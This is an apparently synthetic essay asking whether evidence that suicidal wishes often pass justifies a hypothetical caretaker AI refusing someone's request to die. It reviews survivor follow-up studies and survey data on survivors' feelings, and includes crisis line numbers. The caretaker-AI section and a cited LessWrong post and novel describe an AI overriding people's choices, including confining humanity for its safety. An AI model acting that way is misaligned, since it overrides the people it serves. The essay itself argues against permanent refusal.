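# Do passing suicidal wishes justify treating a request to die as a mistake?

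## The argument from changed minds to mistaken wishes

A wish to die is a desire to be dead, whether or not the person acts on it or asks anyone for help. Such wishes often pass. Researchers have studied this by following people for years after a suicide attempt (a non-fatal act of self-injury with at least some intent to die), asking survivors how they feel about being alive, measuring how long suicidal crises last, and counting deaths before and after a method of suicide became harder to access. The findings are important for suicide prevention. People also cite them in a philosophical dispute about whether others may override someone's request to die. A newer version of that dispute concerns what a very capable AI that looks after human welfare should do when a person asks it to let them die.

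In a 2011 quotations thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, a commenter cited a news article on a follow-up study of people whom others had stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge. Roughly nine in ten of them did not later die by suicide. The commenter concluded that for anyone who ever wants to die by suicide "there's a 90% chance you're wrong". Another person replied that people who are stopped may differ from people who aren't. A third thought the figure could show at most that a person either is wrong already or will be wrong after surviving.

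The comment packs several inferences into one line. Spelled out, they are:

1. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide.
2. So the wish to die usually passes if the person stays alive.
3. So the wish was a mistake.
4. So this person's wish, here and now, is probably a mistake too.
5. So an AI charged with this person's welfare may refuse to act on it.

Step 1 is a factual claim that follow-up studies can settle. The figure of nine in ten is standard in the field. It appears in *Attempters’ Longterm Survival*, a page from Means Matter, Harvard's campaign for means restriction (making a method of suicide harder to reach). The page also gives the results of a 2002 review of 90 follow-up studies. About 7% of the people in those studies (range 5 to 11%) eventually died by suicide, about 23% made another, non-fatal attempt, and 70% made no further attempt.

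Even on these numbers, surviving is not the same as ceasing to wish for death. Nearly a quarter of the people made another attempt and lived, so they count as survivors although the wish came back at least once. Some of the 70% may have gone on wishing to die without acting on it. The review's title also refers to self-harm, which means deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning whatever the intent. The studies may therefore include people who never wished to die, and their survival doesn't show that such a wish passed. Means Matter says only that the survival rate is "consistent with" the observation that crises are often short, and that more chronic risk factors may underlie them.

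Direct support for step 2 would have to come from evidence about the wish itself: interviews with survivors, records of how long crises and decisions last, and studies of what people do when a method becomes unavailable, including how many turn to another method or place (substitution). It would also require choosing a period, because a transient wish is one that would lapse within a stated period if the person stayed alive, and a lasting wish is one that would persist through it. If the period is ten years, a wish that would lapse by the evening and one that would lapse after eight years both count as transient, but they hardly call for the same response.

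### What "mistake" can mean

Data on how many suicidal wishes pass cannot show that those wishes were mistakes unless we specify what kind of mistake we mean.

Sometimes people who call a wish to die a mistake mean that it will not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suicide* entry describes the suicidal impulse as often transient and liable to fade on its own, and notes that only some suicidal people plan at length. On this view, the person wrongly predicts that a passing state of mind will be permanent.

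Sometimes they mean that the person is ambivalent, wishing both to live and to die. According to the same entry, suicidal people are often in this state, hoping that someone will step in and letting others see that hope. A statement like "I want to die" is then true but incomplete. The error doesn't depend on a later change of mind, because the person already wishes to live, and anyone who takes the statement at face value overlooks that wish.

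People who call a wish to die a mistake sometimes mean that it rests on false beliefs or a distorted mood. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1975 that depression makes people estimate probabilities badly and focus on present suffering at the expense of possible future goods. His test was whether the person would choose the future that ends soon or one of the longer ones if they made the best use of information and took all their desires into account. If they would choose a longer one, the wish to die was a mistake in this sense. The encyclopedia entry cautions that mental illness does not by itself make someone irrational or unable to decide, and that a person who feels isolated may really be isolated. In that case, the isolation is what needs to be put right.

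Even in ordinary cases, how long a wish to die lasts does not settle whether it rests on a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes for twenty years that their family does not care about them may have a lasting wish based on that false belief. Someone in severe pain may judge the pain correctly while wanting to die, even if the wish passes once doctors find a treatment that works. Margaret Battin, another philosopher the entry cites, lists five conditions for a rational decision to die: sound reasoning, a realistic view of the world, adequate information, the avoidance of future harm, and a fit with the person's most fundamental interests and commitments. None of these conditions requires the wish to have lasted for a particular length of time.

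Even if a figure like 90% were exactly right about how many suicidal wishes pass, it would not be the share that rest on distorted judgement or the share that come from people who are divided about dying. Each of those shares needs its own evidence, from what people say at the time and from some check on whether their beliefs are true. Philosophers also disagree about whether a later change of mind can show that the earlier wish was a mistake.

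### From the group to the person

Step 4 applies a statistic about many people to one person. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group. If one in ten of a shop's parcels arrives late, the base rate is one in ten, and that is a sensible first guess at the chance that a parcel ordered this morning will be late, before anything else is known about it. The reference class is the group whose base rate someone applies. For a parcel going overseas in the week before Christmas, the shop's overseas parcels in December are a better reference class than all its parcels.

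The nine-in-ten figure covers people who made an attempt, received medical care and lived. Someone who asks an AI to let them die may have made no attempt. They may be 25 and two days into a crisis, or 80 and terminally ill, with a request they have repeated for two years. Means Matter also points out that most people who die by suicide in the United States made no earlier attempt, so the people in follow-up studies are not a sample of everyone who wishes to die. Comparing the person with a narrower group of similar people helps up to a point, but the narrower the group, the fewer people there are to count.

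The base rate still has some value. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter fell back on a more modest claim, that the base rate is a starting point and only exceptional information about oneself should move a person far from it. That seems about right for somebody who knows little else, provided the reference class fits, but it carries less weight for an observer who knows a lot about the individual.

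At present nobody knows enough to do much better. In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, points out that the known risk factors, such as isolation, job loss, chronic pain and depression, are so common that most people who have them will never attempt suicide. Any one warning sign therefore gives a false alarm far more often than a correct warning, and Cholbi cites a prominent researcher who says experts predict suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin flip. The commenter took the rarity of later suicide as a reason to distrust the wish, while Cholbi takes a similar rarity as a reason to distrust the people who intervene, since most of those they act on were not going to die by suicide anyway. The two uses are compatible, but anyone who relies on this rarity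 for one purpose ought to accept it for the other.

### The caretaker AI

The last step introduces a hypothetical agent, called here the caretaker AI, which has the power to grant or refuse requests to die and aims to serve the person's welfare. It is very well informed about the person and about what has happened to others like them. No existing system fits this description, and a chatbot that someone in distress might use today has neither the knowledge nor the authority. Doctors and relatives are often poorly informed, short of time or worried about the law, and any of these may explain their caution. Imagining a caretaker AI removes most of these complications and leaves the question of whether a person's probable change of mind is a good enough reason to refuse them.

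The worry behind the scenario is older than current AI. Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and 1995 and published it in 2002. Its AI has built-in laws that rank protecting human life above obeying human orders. According to the novel's page on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia, the AI gains control over matter and energy and moves everyone into an artificial world where no harm can reach them, which irritates a woman it has saved from terminal cancer.

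In a question posted to LessWrong in 2025, *How likely is AGI to force us all to be happy forever*, the poster reasoned that people generally stop one another from dying by suicide, that an AI might treat any finite lifespan as a form of suicide, and that it might therefore never let anyone's life end. One respondent accepted that this was possible but pointed out that human rules are often softer. Some people would permit the choice if they agreed that the person's circumstances were bad enough, and others if the desire was clearly "a fixed, stable thing". The first condition guards against poor judgement, and the second against acting on a wish that will pass. The respondent thought it less than 50% likely that people would deliberately build in the strictest rule forever.

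### Five things it could do

"May refuse" in step 5 is too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry defines paternalism as interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, solely because the one who interferes believes it will be good for them. Soft paternalism allows interference only because the choice may not be informed, competent or voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's example, a walker who cannot understand a shouted warning is about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and then let him decide. Hard paternalism allows interference for a person's good even when the choice is informed, competent and voluntary, as when the law makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet although she knows the risks and prefers to ride without one.

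A caretaker AI would have at least five responses open to it:

- Ask. It finds out what the person means, how long they have felt this way, what brought it on and what would have to change.
- Offer help. It proposes treatment, company, pain relief or a change in whatever lies behind the wish, and the person can say no.
- Delay. It puts off its answer to a stated date.
- Refuse for now. It says no, gives no date, and says what would reopen the question, such as recovery from a depressive episode.
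- Refuse for good. It says no, and nothing the person could later say or show would alter the answer.

The case for asking about a wish to die and offering help hardly depends on the argument from changed minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide, pleading with someone, trying to persuade them that life is worth living, or recommending counselling needs little justification, because it works through the person's own reasoning. It would be right even if most wishes to die were lasting.

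The evidence on changed minds mainly supports delay. If many wishes lapse within some period, waiting that long separates transient wishes from lasting ones, though people with lasting wishes suffer during the wait. The entry on paternalism adds that most people know they are liable to depression, so they would plausibly agree in advance to a short intervention that checks for it and tries to treat it. Refusing a request for now goes further and relies on something about the particular person, such as signs of ambivalence or a belief that is probably false. Both responses fit soft paternalism.

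The fact that many suicidal wishes pass does not justify refusing a request to die permanently. If a person's wish has outlasted every waiting period, their beliefs have held up and their treatment is finished, the wish is no longer likely to be transient or confused, however likely that was at the start. Continuing to refuse then requires hard paternalism or a separate moral view about ending life, and follow-up studies do not establish either.

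The usual argument for erring on the side of life also supports only temporary intervention. The argument is that death is irreversible and every other good depends on being alive, so when nobody can tell whether a choice to die is rational, it is better to step in, and a person whose choice was rational can still make it later. That person can still choose after a night in hospital, but not if an AI could refuse the request for ever.

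Cholbi argues against the presumption that others always have good enough reason to prevent a suicide for the person's sake. He sets three tests that any such intervention has to pass. The person must be likely to die by suicide without it, it must work better than measures the person agrees to, and it must leave their life as a whole better. The first test changes for the caretaker AI, because the person is asking to die and agreeing would bring about the death. The AI has to predict whether the wish will last. The other two tests still apply, and a refusal that keeps someone alive without easing whatever made them want to die does not easily pass either. Cholbi also reports that help people consent to appears more likely to succeed than help forced on them. That favours asking and offering help first, and continuing with both through any delay or refusal.

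If you are thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call 116 123 in the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, the International Association for Suicide Prevention can point you to help.

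## Follow-up studies of people who survived an attempt

The LessWrong commenter's figure of nine in ten goes back to Richard Seiden's 1978 study of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is probably the most quoted follow-up study in suicide prevention, and it contains an error that makes the follow-up look about three times as long as it was. Many other researchers have followed people after a suicide attempt, and their results support the claim that most survivors do not later die by suicide. The size of that majority depends a good deal on whom they followed and for how long.

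### The Golden Gate Bridge study

Seiden tested the belief that people stopped at one place will simply die by suicide somewhere else. He searched California's death certificates for the 515 people who had been restrained at the bridge between its opening in May 1937 and the end of 1971. Twenty-five of them (4.9%) had died by suicide by the end of 1971. For comparison, he followed 184 people who had come to the emergency room of a large city hospital in 1956 and 1957 after an attempt unrelated to the bridge. Thirteen of them (7.1%) had died by suicide by the same date.

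The 4.9% figure may be too low, because California's death certificates would not include people who had moved to another state and died there. The study may also include people who would have turned back on their own, since most of the 515 were stopped before they injured themselves.

People usually quote the result with a length of time. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that 94% had not died by suicide "after a median follow-up of 26 years", but the 26 years are not a length of follow-up. If they were, the result would be very strong evidence, because a wish that has led to no suicide in a quarter of a century has probably gone or at least weakened.

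According to the paper, the median case among the 515 people occurred 26 years and 7 months after the bridge opened in May 1937, or around the end of 1963. Seiden counted deaths only through the end of 1971, so the median follow-up was about eight years, and someone stopped in the autumn of 1971 was followed for a few weeks.

The same slip affects the paper's suicide rate. Researchers express such rates per person-year, meaning one person followed for one year. The paper gives 13,690 person-years, which is 515 people multiplied by 26 years and 7 months. With 25 deaths, that comes to 183 suicides per 100,000 people a year.

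The paper's tables allow a better estimate because they group the 515 people by the period in which the encounter took place. Counting everyone in a period from its midpoint to the end of 1971 gives about 4,950 person-years and a rate of about 505 per 100,000 a year. These figures are approximate because they rely on midpoints. The printed total can't be right on any assumption, because the most it could be is about 11,000 person-years. Half of the group was followed for no more than 8 years, and the other half for no more than the 34 and a half years the bridge had been open.

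The correction changes the comparison with the hospital patients, whose rate was 471 per 100,000 a year, based on a reasonable follow-up of about 15 years. At the printed rate of 183, the people stopped at the bridge seemed less than half as likely to die by suicide in any given year. At the corrected rate of 505, the two groups are about level, and with 25 deaths among the people stopped and 13 among the hospital patients, a modest difference couldn't be distinguished from chance. Seiden's data therefore don't show that people who are stopped are at lower risk than people who reach a hospital after an attempt, though they may differ from people who aren't stopped, as one reply in the LessWrong thread suggested.

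It remains true that, as far as California's records show, about 95% of the group had not died by suicide over a typical follow-up of 8 years. If the suicide rate had stayed at 505 per 100,000 people per year for 26 years, about one in eight would have died by suicide. Rates usually fall with time, so the real share would probably have been lower. The 26-year figure is still in use, even if someone has published a correction.

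### What the pooled studies show

A single group of 515 people is too little evidence to rely on this heavily, but three reviews have combined the results of many follow-up studies.

Means Matter relies on a 2002 review by Owens, Horrocks and House, *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*. The review's figure of about 7% dying by suicide is for follow-up of more than nine years, while the median within one year was 2%. Four in five of the studies came from Europe, and the British ones had particularly low rates.

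Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, added newer work to the same 90 studies and ended up with 177 papers. They included anyone who had come to a health service after self-harm, but left out studies with fewer than 50 people and studies limited to one psychiatric disorder or one age group. Their estimates are lower than the 2002 figures, especially at ten years.

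Neither review separates people who wished to die from people who did not. In *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt* (2022), Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues tried to address this by pooling 41 studies of suicide attempts only.

| Review | Whom the studies followed | Died by suicide within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | People who had self-harmed | 2% | not given | around 7% (after more than 9 years) |
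| Carroll and colleagues | People who had self-harmed | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Demesmaeker and colleagues | People who had made a suicide attempt | 2.8% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

The gap between the last two rows is mostly what one would expect from the two definitions. Suppose 100 people come to hospital after harming themselves, and 55 of them (a number invented for this example) had at least some intent to die. If 7.4% of those 55 die by suicide within ten years, that is about four people. If hardly any of the other 45 do, the rate for all 100 is about 4%, just over half the rate among those who had some intent to die. The definitions can't be the whole explanation, because people who harm themselves without wanting to die do sometimes die by suicide later. The two reviews also drew on different sets of studies, and Demesmaeker and colleagues found that rates varied widely with diagnosis, age group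 and type of study.

The review of attempts is more relevant to the argument from changed minds because it is meant to exclude people who never wished to die. The attempts-only figure shows that a little over 92% of survivors had not died by suicide ten years later, with a margin of error of roughly 90% to 95%. The commenter's nine in ten is therefore about right over that period.

The small rise in the Carroll figure between five and ten years is weak evidence of how risk changes over that period, because the two estimates draw on different sets of studies and their margins overlap almost completely (3.2 to 4.8% and 3.1 to 5.6%). Carroll and colleagues noted that the few studies with longer follow-up suggested that the risk kept rising.

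An average over so many studies also combines groups with very different risks. At one year, Carroll and colleagues put the risk at 2.7% for men and 1.2% for women. Study populations that were older than average had a rate of 2.4%, against 1.1% for younger ones. Age and sex together accounted for 69% of the variation in suicide rates between studies. An 80-year-old man and a 20-year-old woman who have both survived an attempt therefore belong in different reference classes.

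### After ten years

Ten years is a short time in the life of someone who is 30, and a few researchers have followed people for much longer.

Suominen, Isometsä and colleagues (2004), in *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, traced 98 of 100 consecutive patients who had entered a Helsinki hospital after an attempt in 1963. By the end of 2000, 13 had died by suicide, 6 of the 71 women and 7 of the 27 men. Eight of those deaths came at least 15 years after the attempt, so a ten-year study would have missed most of them. The numbers are small and all the patients had used the same method, so the results are hard to generalise. Still, the count of suicides is probably close to complete, because almost every patient was traced and the Finnish authorities investigate every sudden or unexpected death.

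A larger Swedish group had a lower rate. Probert-Lindström, Berge and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term risk factors for suicide in suicide attempters*, followed 1,044 people whom a hospital in southern Sweden had treated between 1987 and 1998. After 21 to 32 years, 7.2% had died by suicide, and 53% of those deaths came within five years of the attempt. At the time of the attempt, staff had scored each person on the Suicide Intent Scale, a standard measure of how seriously someone intended to die. A high score predicted a higher risk of suicide for the first five years but was not a useful predictor after that. This suggests that the strength of a person's wish to die at the time of an attempt is a poor guide to what they will want a decade later.

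Many people in both groups died of causes other than suicide. By the end of follow-up, 54 of the 98 people in Helsinki had died, as had 37.6% of those in southern Sweden. Someone who dies of heart disease twelve years after an attempt is correctly counted as not having died by suicide, but that is little evidence of whether they had come to want to live.

Some of those other deaths are hard to classify. In Helsinki the share of suicides rises from 13% to 16% if deaths from undetermined causes are included, and to 19% if accidents are included too. Niwhede, Berge and colleagues (2025), in *Substance Use Problems and Death of Despair in a 32-Year Follow-Up Study*, returned to the southern Swedish group and examined deaths from alcohol and drugs alongside suicides. People with substance use problems at the time of the attempt were not at clearly higher risk of suicide than the rest, but they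 were more likely to die from alcohol or drugs. Counting only suicides groups all these other deaths with the reassuring outcomes.

The largest of the long studies found that the risk of suicide after an attempt depended heavily on the person's illness. *Risk of suicide after suicide attempt according to coexisting psychiatric disorder* (Tidemalm, Långström and colleagues, 2008) used national registers to follow 39,685 people admitted to Swedish hospitals after an attempt between 1973 and 1982, tracking deaths up to 2003. The study's groups add up to 4,411 suicides, or 11.1% of the people followed.

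| Diagnosis at the time of the attempt | Men who died by suicide | Women who died by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 38.5% | 24.1% |
| Bipolar disorder or severe recurrent depression | 35.7% | 20.1% |
| Anxiety disorder | 19.8% | 11.0% |
| Personality disorder | 19.8% | 10.7% |
| Drug misuse | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Other depression | 15.9% | 12.8% |
| Alcohol misuse | 13.4% | 12.5% |
| No recorded disorder | 11.2% | 7.1% |
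| Adjustment disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder | 9.4% | 6.7% |

These rates are higher than the pooled ones, partly because the follow-up was longer. Tidemalm and colleagues also included only people hospitalized after an attempt, and they counted probable suicides as well as certain ones. The diagnoses reflect the psychiatry of the 1970s, when Swedish doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder only in the more obvious cases. The "no recorded disorder" group surely includes people with milder or undiagnosed illness.

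Most people in every group in the table had not died by suicide two or three decades later, including more than 60% of men with schizophrenia, the group with the highest rate. But the table makes it harder to use both "it will pass" and "it is the illness talking" to support the same conclusion. Richard Brandt worried that depression distorts judgement, which would make the wishes of severely depressed people the most likely to be mistakes. In this study, people with severe mood disorders were also among the most likely to die by suicide, so the claim that the danger will pass is weakest for the people to whom the claim of distorted judgement applies best. Their wishes may well have passed with better treatment, but the death registers can't confirm that.

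### When the deaths happen

Suicides continue for decades after an attempt, but in most of these studies they are concentrated soon after it. In the Swedish registers, 39% of suicides during 21 to 31 years of follow-up occurred in the first year. Among men with bipolar disorder or severe recurrent depression, the figure was 64%.

*Suicide risk following hospital attendance with self-harm*, published by Ireland's National Suicide Research Foundation, summarises a national study of 23,764 people who came to hospital after self-harm between 2015 and 2017. Within twelve months, 0.92% had died by suicide, about 81 times the rate in the general population. Of all the suicides in up to three years of follow-up, 39% happened in the first month. In *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide*, Nguyen, Karemyr and colleagues (2026) followed 77,647 Swedes whose first hospital-treated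 self-harm came between the ages of 10 and 24. Within a year, 0.26% had died by suicide. The risk of both repeated self-harm and suicide attempts was highest in the first month.

The wish to die probably fades within weeks or months for many survivors, but the falling death rate does not show that it does so for most. If a small number of people are at very high risk and most are at low risk, the high-risk group will have most of its deaths early, and the average risk among those who remain will fall even if nobody's state of mind has changed. Both things can happen at once, and a count of deaths by month does not separate them.

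*Suicidal Career in Severe Depression among Long-Term Survivors* (Crona, Mossberg and Brådvik, 2013) gives better evidence that individuals change. The researchers telephoned 75 people who had been inpatients with severe depression in Lund, Sweden, between 1956 and 1969, and asked about the 37 to 53 years since. Twenty-nine had attempted suicide at some point, 13 of them more than once. For 11 of those 13, all the attempts fell within five years. But half of those who had attempted suicide went on having depressive episodes for 13 years or more after their last attempt, and ten people had been depressed for 30 years or more without another attempt.

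This suggests that people can stop acting on a wish to die without first recovering from the illness behind it. It doesn't show whether they stopped having the wish, because the interviewers asked about attempts. The sample is also skewed towards people who did well. Of the 1,206 original patients, the researchers looked only for the 471 who were young enough to be alive, and 196 of those had died. Many others could not be traced, were too ill or did not want to take part. An earlier study of patients from the same hospital had found that those who kept making attempts throughout their illness were more likely to die by suicide, and the 2006 telephone interviews could not include people who had died this way.

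### Counting deaths and counting wishes

Mortality data can show whether people survived in the years after an attempt, but not whether they stopped wishing to die. In *Five-Year Outcomes of First Suicide Attempts*, Nicolau-Subires, Irigoyen-Otiñano and colleagues (2025) followed 387 people in Lleida, Spain, after a first suicide attempt, counting only acts with evidence of intent to die. After five years, 7 people (1.8%) had died by suicide, a lower share than in the pooled figures. But 37.2% had made at least one further attempt, and more than a quarter of those had made three or more.

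Because these researchers also required intent to die for the later attempts, the 37.2% figure implies that the wish to die went away and stayed away for five years in roughly 63% of the group at most. The true share is surely smaller, since some people will have wished to die again without acting on it. Even 63% is well below nine in ten. The share may be lower or higher elsewhere. Carroll and colleagues put non-fatal repetition at 16.3% after one year and 22.4% after five, but they counted all self-harm, whatever the intent.

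Even the counts of repeat attempts are incomplete. Carroll and colleagues found that 13.7% of patients repeated self-harm within a year in studies that relied on hospital admissions, compared with 21.9% in studies that asked the patients. Many people who harm themselves again don't go back to the hospital, so register studies miss them. The registers also don't record intent, so Nguyen and colleagues had to infer which acts were suicide attempts from the method and from whether the person stayed in hospital.

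Death rates from follow-up studies do not show, even roughly, which survivors had a lasting wish to die and which had a passing one. About 7% of people who survive an attempt die by suicide within ten years, and some of them had only a passing wish. Someone who dies three weeks after an attempt might have felt quite differently after three months. Other survivors stay alive despite a persistent wish to die. Researchers have asked survivors directly how they feel about being alive, and those answers are better evidence on this point than any death rate.

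### The people who died at the first attempt

Follow-up studies can include only people who survived, so they leave out the many people who died at their first attempt.

Researchers in Olmsted County, Minnesota, were able to include people who died at their first attempt because a shared system links nearly all residents' medical records, including the coroner's. They identified 1,490 residents whose first known suicide attempt came to medical attention between 1986 and 2007, and followed the survivors until the end of 2010. Forty-eight people died at that first attempt. Of the 1,442 who survived, 33 later died by suicide, 27 of them within a year.

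An ordinary follow-up study, which counts only people who survived their first attempt, would have reported 33 suicides among 1,442 people, or 2.3%. Counting everyone who made a first attempt gives 81 suicides among 1,490 people, or 5.4%. Nearly 60% of those 81 people died at the first attempt. An earlier Finnish study of every suicide in the country in one year found a similar share, 56%.

The newest data have the same omission. Nguyen and colleagues had to exclude 366 young people who died by suicide during the first episode. In the year that followed, 205 of the remaining 77,647 died by suicide, fewer than had died in the first episode. The count of 366 does not include people who died without ever reaching a hospital.

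None of this makes the argument's first claim false, because that claim is only about survivors. Most people who attempt suicide do not die by suicide even when first-attempt deaths are included, at least among attempts that come to medical attention, where the Minnesota figure is about 95%. But findings about survivors may not hold for everyone who has ever wanted to die. The people who died at the first attempt may have been more settled in their wish than the survivors, in which case studying only survivors makes such wishes look more fleeting than they are. Or the difference may have been largely a matter of circumstance, and their wishes would have passed as often as anyone else's. No follow-up study can settle which is true, because the people who died cannot be followed up.

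### Survivors who got help

In Olmsted County, about seven in ten survivors who reached a hospital left with a psychiatric follow-up appointment. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the kind of hospital care, these survivors' odds of later dying by suicide were about a fifth of the odds for those without an appointment. In Ireland, 73% of the people who came to hospital had a psychosocial assessment.

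It is hard to say how much the help contributed. The Minnesota appointments were not assigned at random, so the people who got one may already have been at lower risk or more willing to accept care. The Irish researchers found no significant link between a psychiatric review and later suicide. Carroll and colleagues found no sign that suicide after self-harm was rarer in studies published since 2000 than in earlier ones, which is discouraging if care improved in that time. In Lund, patients who had attempted suicide were as likely to have had adequate treatment for their depression as patients who had not attempted it.

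These survival rates describe people who lived through an attempt and mostly received some care, often of uneven quality. Very few of the studies followed anyone whom nobody had tried to help, and none shows how many people would have gone on living if others had prevented their death and done nothing else. An AI that refused a request to die and left the person's pain or isolation as it was would not be justified in assuming that these rates apply.

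## What survivors say about having survived

Writers on suicide prevention often claim that most survivors regret the attempt. If they are right, that is good evidence that the wish to die usually passes.

The evidence that most survivors feel regret is thin. The Trauma and Mental Health Report's *Surviving a Suicide Attempt Brings Mixed Feelings for Many* (2023) relies on Colleen Taffe, a suicide awareness trainer, who said that a majority do, either immediately or after some reflection. She based this on survivors she had worked with, who may differ from those who never talk to anyone about their attempt.

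Researchers repeat the claim too. Ai, Duan and colleagues (2023) mention it as background in *Dissociated deficits of anticipated and experienced regret in at-risk suicidal individuals*, but their experiment couldn't test it. They asked 159 young adults to choose between wheels that won or lost points and to rate how they felt about the result. Only 16 had ever attempted suicide.

Few researchers have asked survivors how they feel about having survived and counted the answers. In the three largest counts discussed here, fewer than half of the survivors were glad to be alive.

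### The first answers

Henriques, Wenzel and colleagues (2005), in *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide*, used existing data on patients who were admitted to a Philadelphia hospital after a suicide attempt between 1970 and 1975. Interviewers had approached the patients within 24 to 48 hours of admission. In answer to one question, patients could say that they regretted the attempt and were glad to be alive, were ambivalent, or wished they had died.

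Of the 393 people who answered, 140 (35.6%) were glad to be alive, 168 (42.7%) were ambivalent and 85 (21.6%) wished they had died. These figures can be used to support opposite conclusions, since nearly four in five people did not wish they had died, but nearly two in three were not clearly glad to be alive. The original group had 499 patients, so the figures leave out 106. Even if all of them had been glad to be alive, the share who were glad would have been 49%.

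Two Canadian teams later used the same three categories. Bhaskaran, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Method of Suicide Attempt and Reaction to Survival*, studied 922 people who came to two Winnipeg hospitals after an attempt. Psychiatrists and trainees interviewed each person, chose the category that fitted best, and recorded a reaction for about 790. Bhatt, Perera and colleagues (2018), in *Profile of suicide attempts and risk factors among psychiatric patients*, asked psychiatric inpatients in Hamilton, Ontario, how they now felt about an attempt. Some attempts were recent, and others could have happened at any time in the person's life.

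| Study | Whom it covers | Glad to be alive | Ambivalent or unsure | Wished they had died, or sorry to have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henriques and colleagues | 393 patients, a day or two after admission | 35.6% | 42.7% | 21.6% |
| Bhaskaran and colleagues | 791 patients, at their first psychiatric assessment | 40.8% | 42.0% | 17.2% |
| Bhatt and colleagues | 130 psychiatric inpatients, at varying times | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% |

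The studies in the table agree fairly well, though they were done decades apart. About one in five survivors wished they had died, and the rest were either glad to be alive or unsure. *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* found more uncertainty in a much smaller group. Of its 15 patients, ten were ambivalent after the attempt and three were disappointed to have survived. One woman was relieved that her children would not grow up without a mother, but felt guiltier towards them than before.

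Some of Bhatt and colleagues' data support the claim that the wish to die passes. Of 130 people, 107 said they had wanted to die at the time of the attempt, and only 24 were now sorry to have recovered. If the same 130 answered both questions, at least 83 of the 107 who had wanted to die were not sorry to have recovered, though many of them were uncertain. They were also recalling their earlier intent and may have misremembered it.

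Some of the regret that researchers record may come from people who hadn't wanted to die, and their regret does not show that a wish to die passed. *Clinical assessment of suicide risk and suicide attempters' self-reported suicide intent* reviewed the medical records of 460 people and found that those who expressed regret were less likely to report having meant to die.

### What the first answer predicts

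The Philadelphia team followed its patients for 5 to 10 years, and 20 of them died by suicide. Eight were among the 85 who had said they wished they had died (9.4%), and 12 were among the 308 who had been glad to have survived or ambivalent (3.9%).

So a person's first reaction to surviving is some guide to their later risk of suicide. After allowing for how long each person was followed, Henriques and colleagues put the risk among those who wished they had died at about 2.6 times the risk among the rest. The margin of error is wide, from 1.06 to 6.34, because there were only 20 deaths. The reaction also predicted suicide no better than facts the researchers already had, such as unemployment or a diagnosis of alcoholism.

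Yet 77 of the 85 people who wished they had died, about nine in ten, did not die by suicide during those years. The LessWrong commenter's figure therefore holds even for these 85, who are a closer match than survivors in general for someone who asks an AI to let them die, because they still wished for death after the attempt. Nobody recorded how many of the 77 went on wishing they had died. Early gladness or ambivalence does not rule out later suicide either, since 12 of the 20 people who died by suicide had not said they wished they had died.

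Henriques and colleagues put the ambivalent patients together with the glad ones, so their results can't show whether ambivalence is reassuring. Bhaskaran and colleagues kept the groups apart and looked at who came back to the same hospitals after another attempt within six months:

- 15 of the 323 people who were glad to be alive (4.6%)
- 42 of the 332 who were ambivalent (12.7%)
- 15 of the 136 who wished to be dead (11.0%)

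The last two figures are too close to tell apart, so over six months, at least, ambivalent people were about as likely to try again as people who still wanted to die. Ambivalent people had almost three times the odds of another attempt as glad people, and adjusting for age, sex, depression, substance abuse and method changed this very little. The study did not count suicides, and it missed repeat attempts by anyone who went to a different hospital or to none.

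### Which way the answers lean

An interview a day or two after a suicide attempt may be too early to show how survivors will come to feel. *The Attempt Was My Own!* (Maple, McKay and Sanford, 2019) describes an earlier study by Chesley and Loring-McNulty in which only 10 of 50 survivors recalled feeling happy or relieved immediately after their attempt. Most remembered feelings such as sadness, disappointment, anger or shame. By the time of the study, many had become glad, grateful or hopeful, though over 30% still felt negatively about having survived.

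That is the nearest thing to evidence for Taffe's majority, and it fits her phrase about a period of reflection. But it rests on 50 people who looked back once. Someone who is doing well may remember the first days as darker than they were, or may be more willing to take part in such a study. The proper test would be to ask the same people soon after the attempt and again years later, but no one seems to have published such a study.

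Other studies of life after an attempt have mixed findings. Maple and colleagues analysed an Australian survey in which 88 people mentioned their own attempt, in some cases decades earlier, and just over half had high or very high levels of current distress. However, distress is not the same as wishing one had died, and the respondents were self-selected. In *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults*, a study of students in the United Kingdom, participants said that suicidal feelings could fade but that they still feared the feelings would return.

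Survivors asked soon after an attempt may also overstate how glad they are to be alive. The researchers who first studied the Philadelphia patients were surprised that hopelessness did not predict later suicide, because it had been a strong predictor among people in hospital with suicidal thoughts. They suspected that the upheaval after an attempt had distorted the hopelessness scores, and it could presumably distort answers about being glad to be alive as well.

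Fear of detention probably also leads some patients to report more gladness than they feel, since a patient who tells a psychiatrist that she wishes she had died may expect the hospital to keep her there. Maple and colleagues cite research in which involuntary hospitalisation, stigma and medication were among the most common reasons for not disclosing suicidal thoughts. If patients do over-report gladness, the true share who were glad in the first days is below the figures in the table, but nobody has measured by how much.

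Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, also point out that the people who died could not be asked. By a rough estimate, this gap could affect the headline shares less than one might fear.

The 20 suicides among the Philadelphia patients after the first interview would alone have barely altered the result of a later survey. If all the other patients had been interviewed again and none had changed their mind, 77 of 373 would have wished they had died, which is 20.6% instead of 21.6%.

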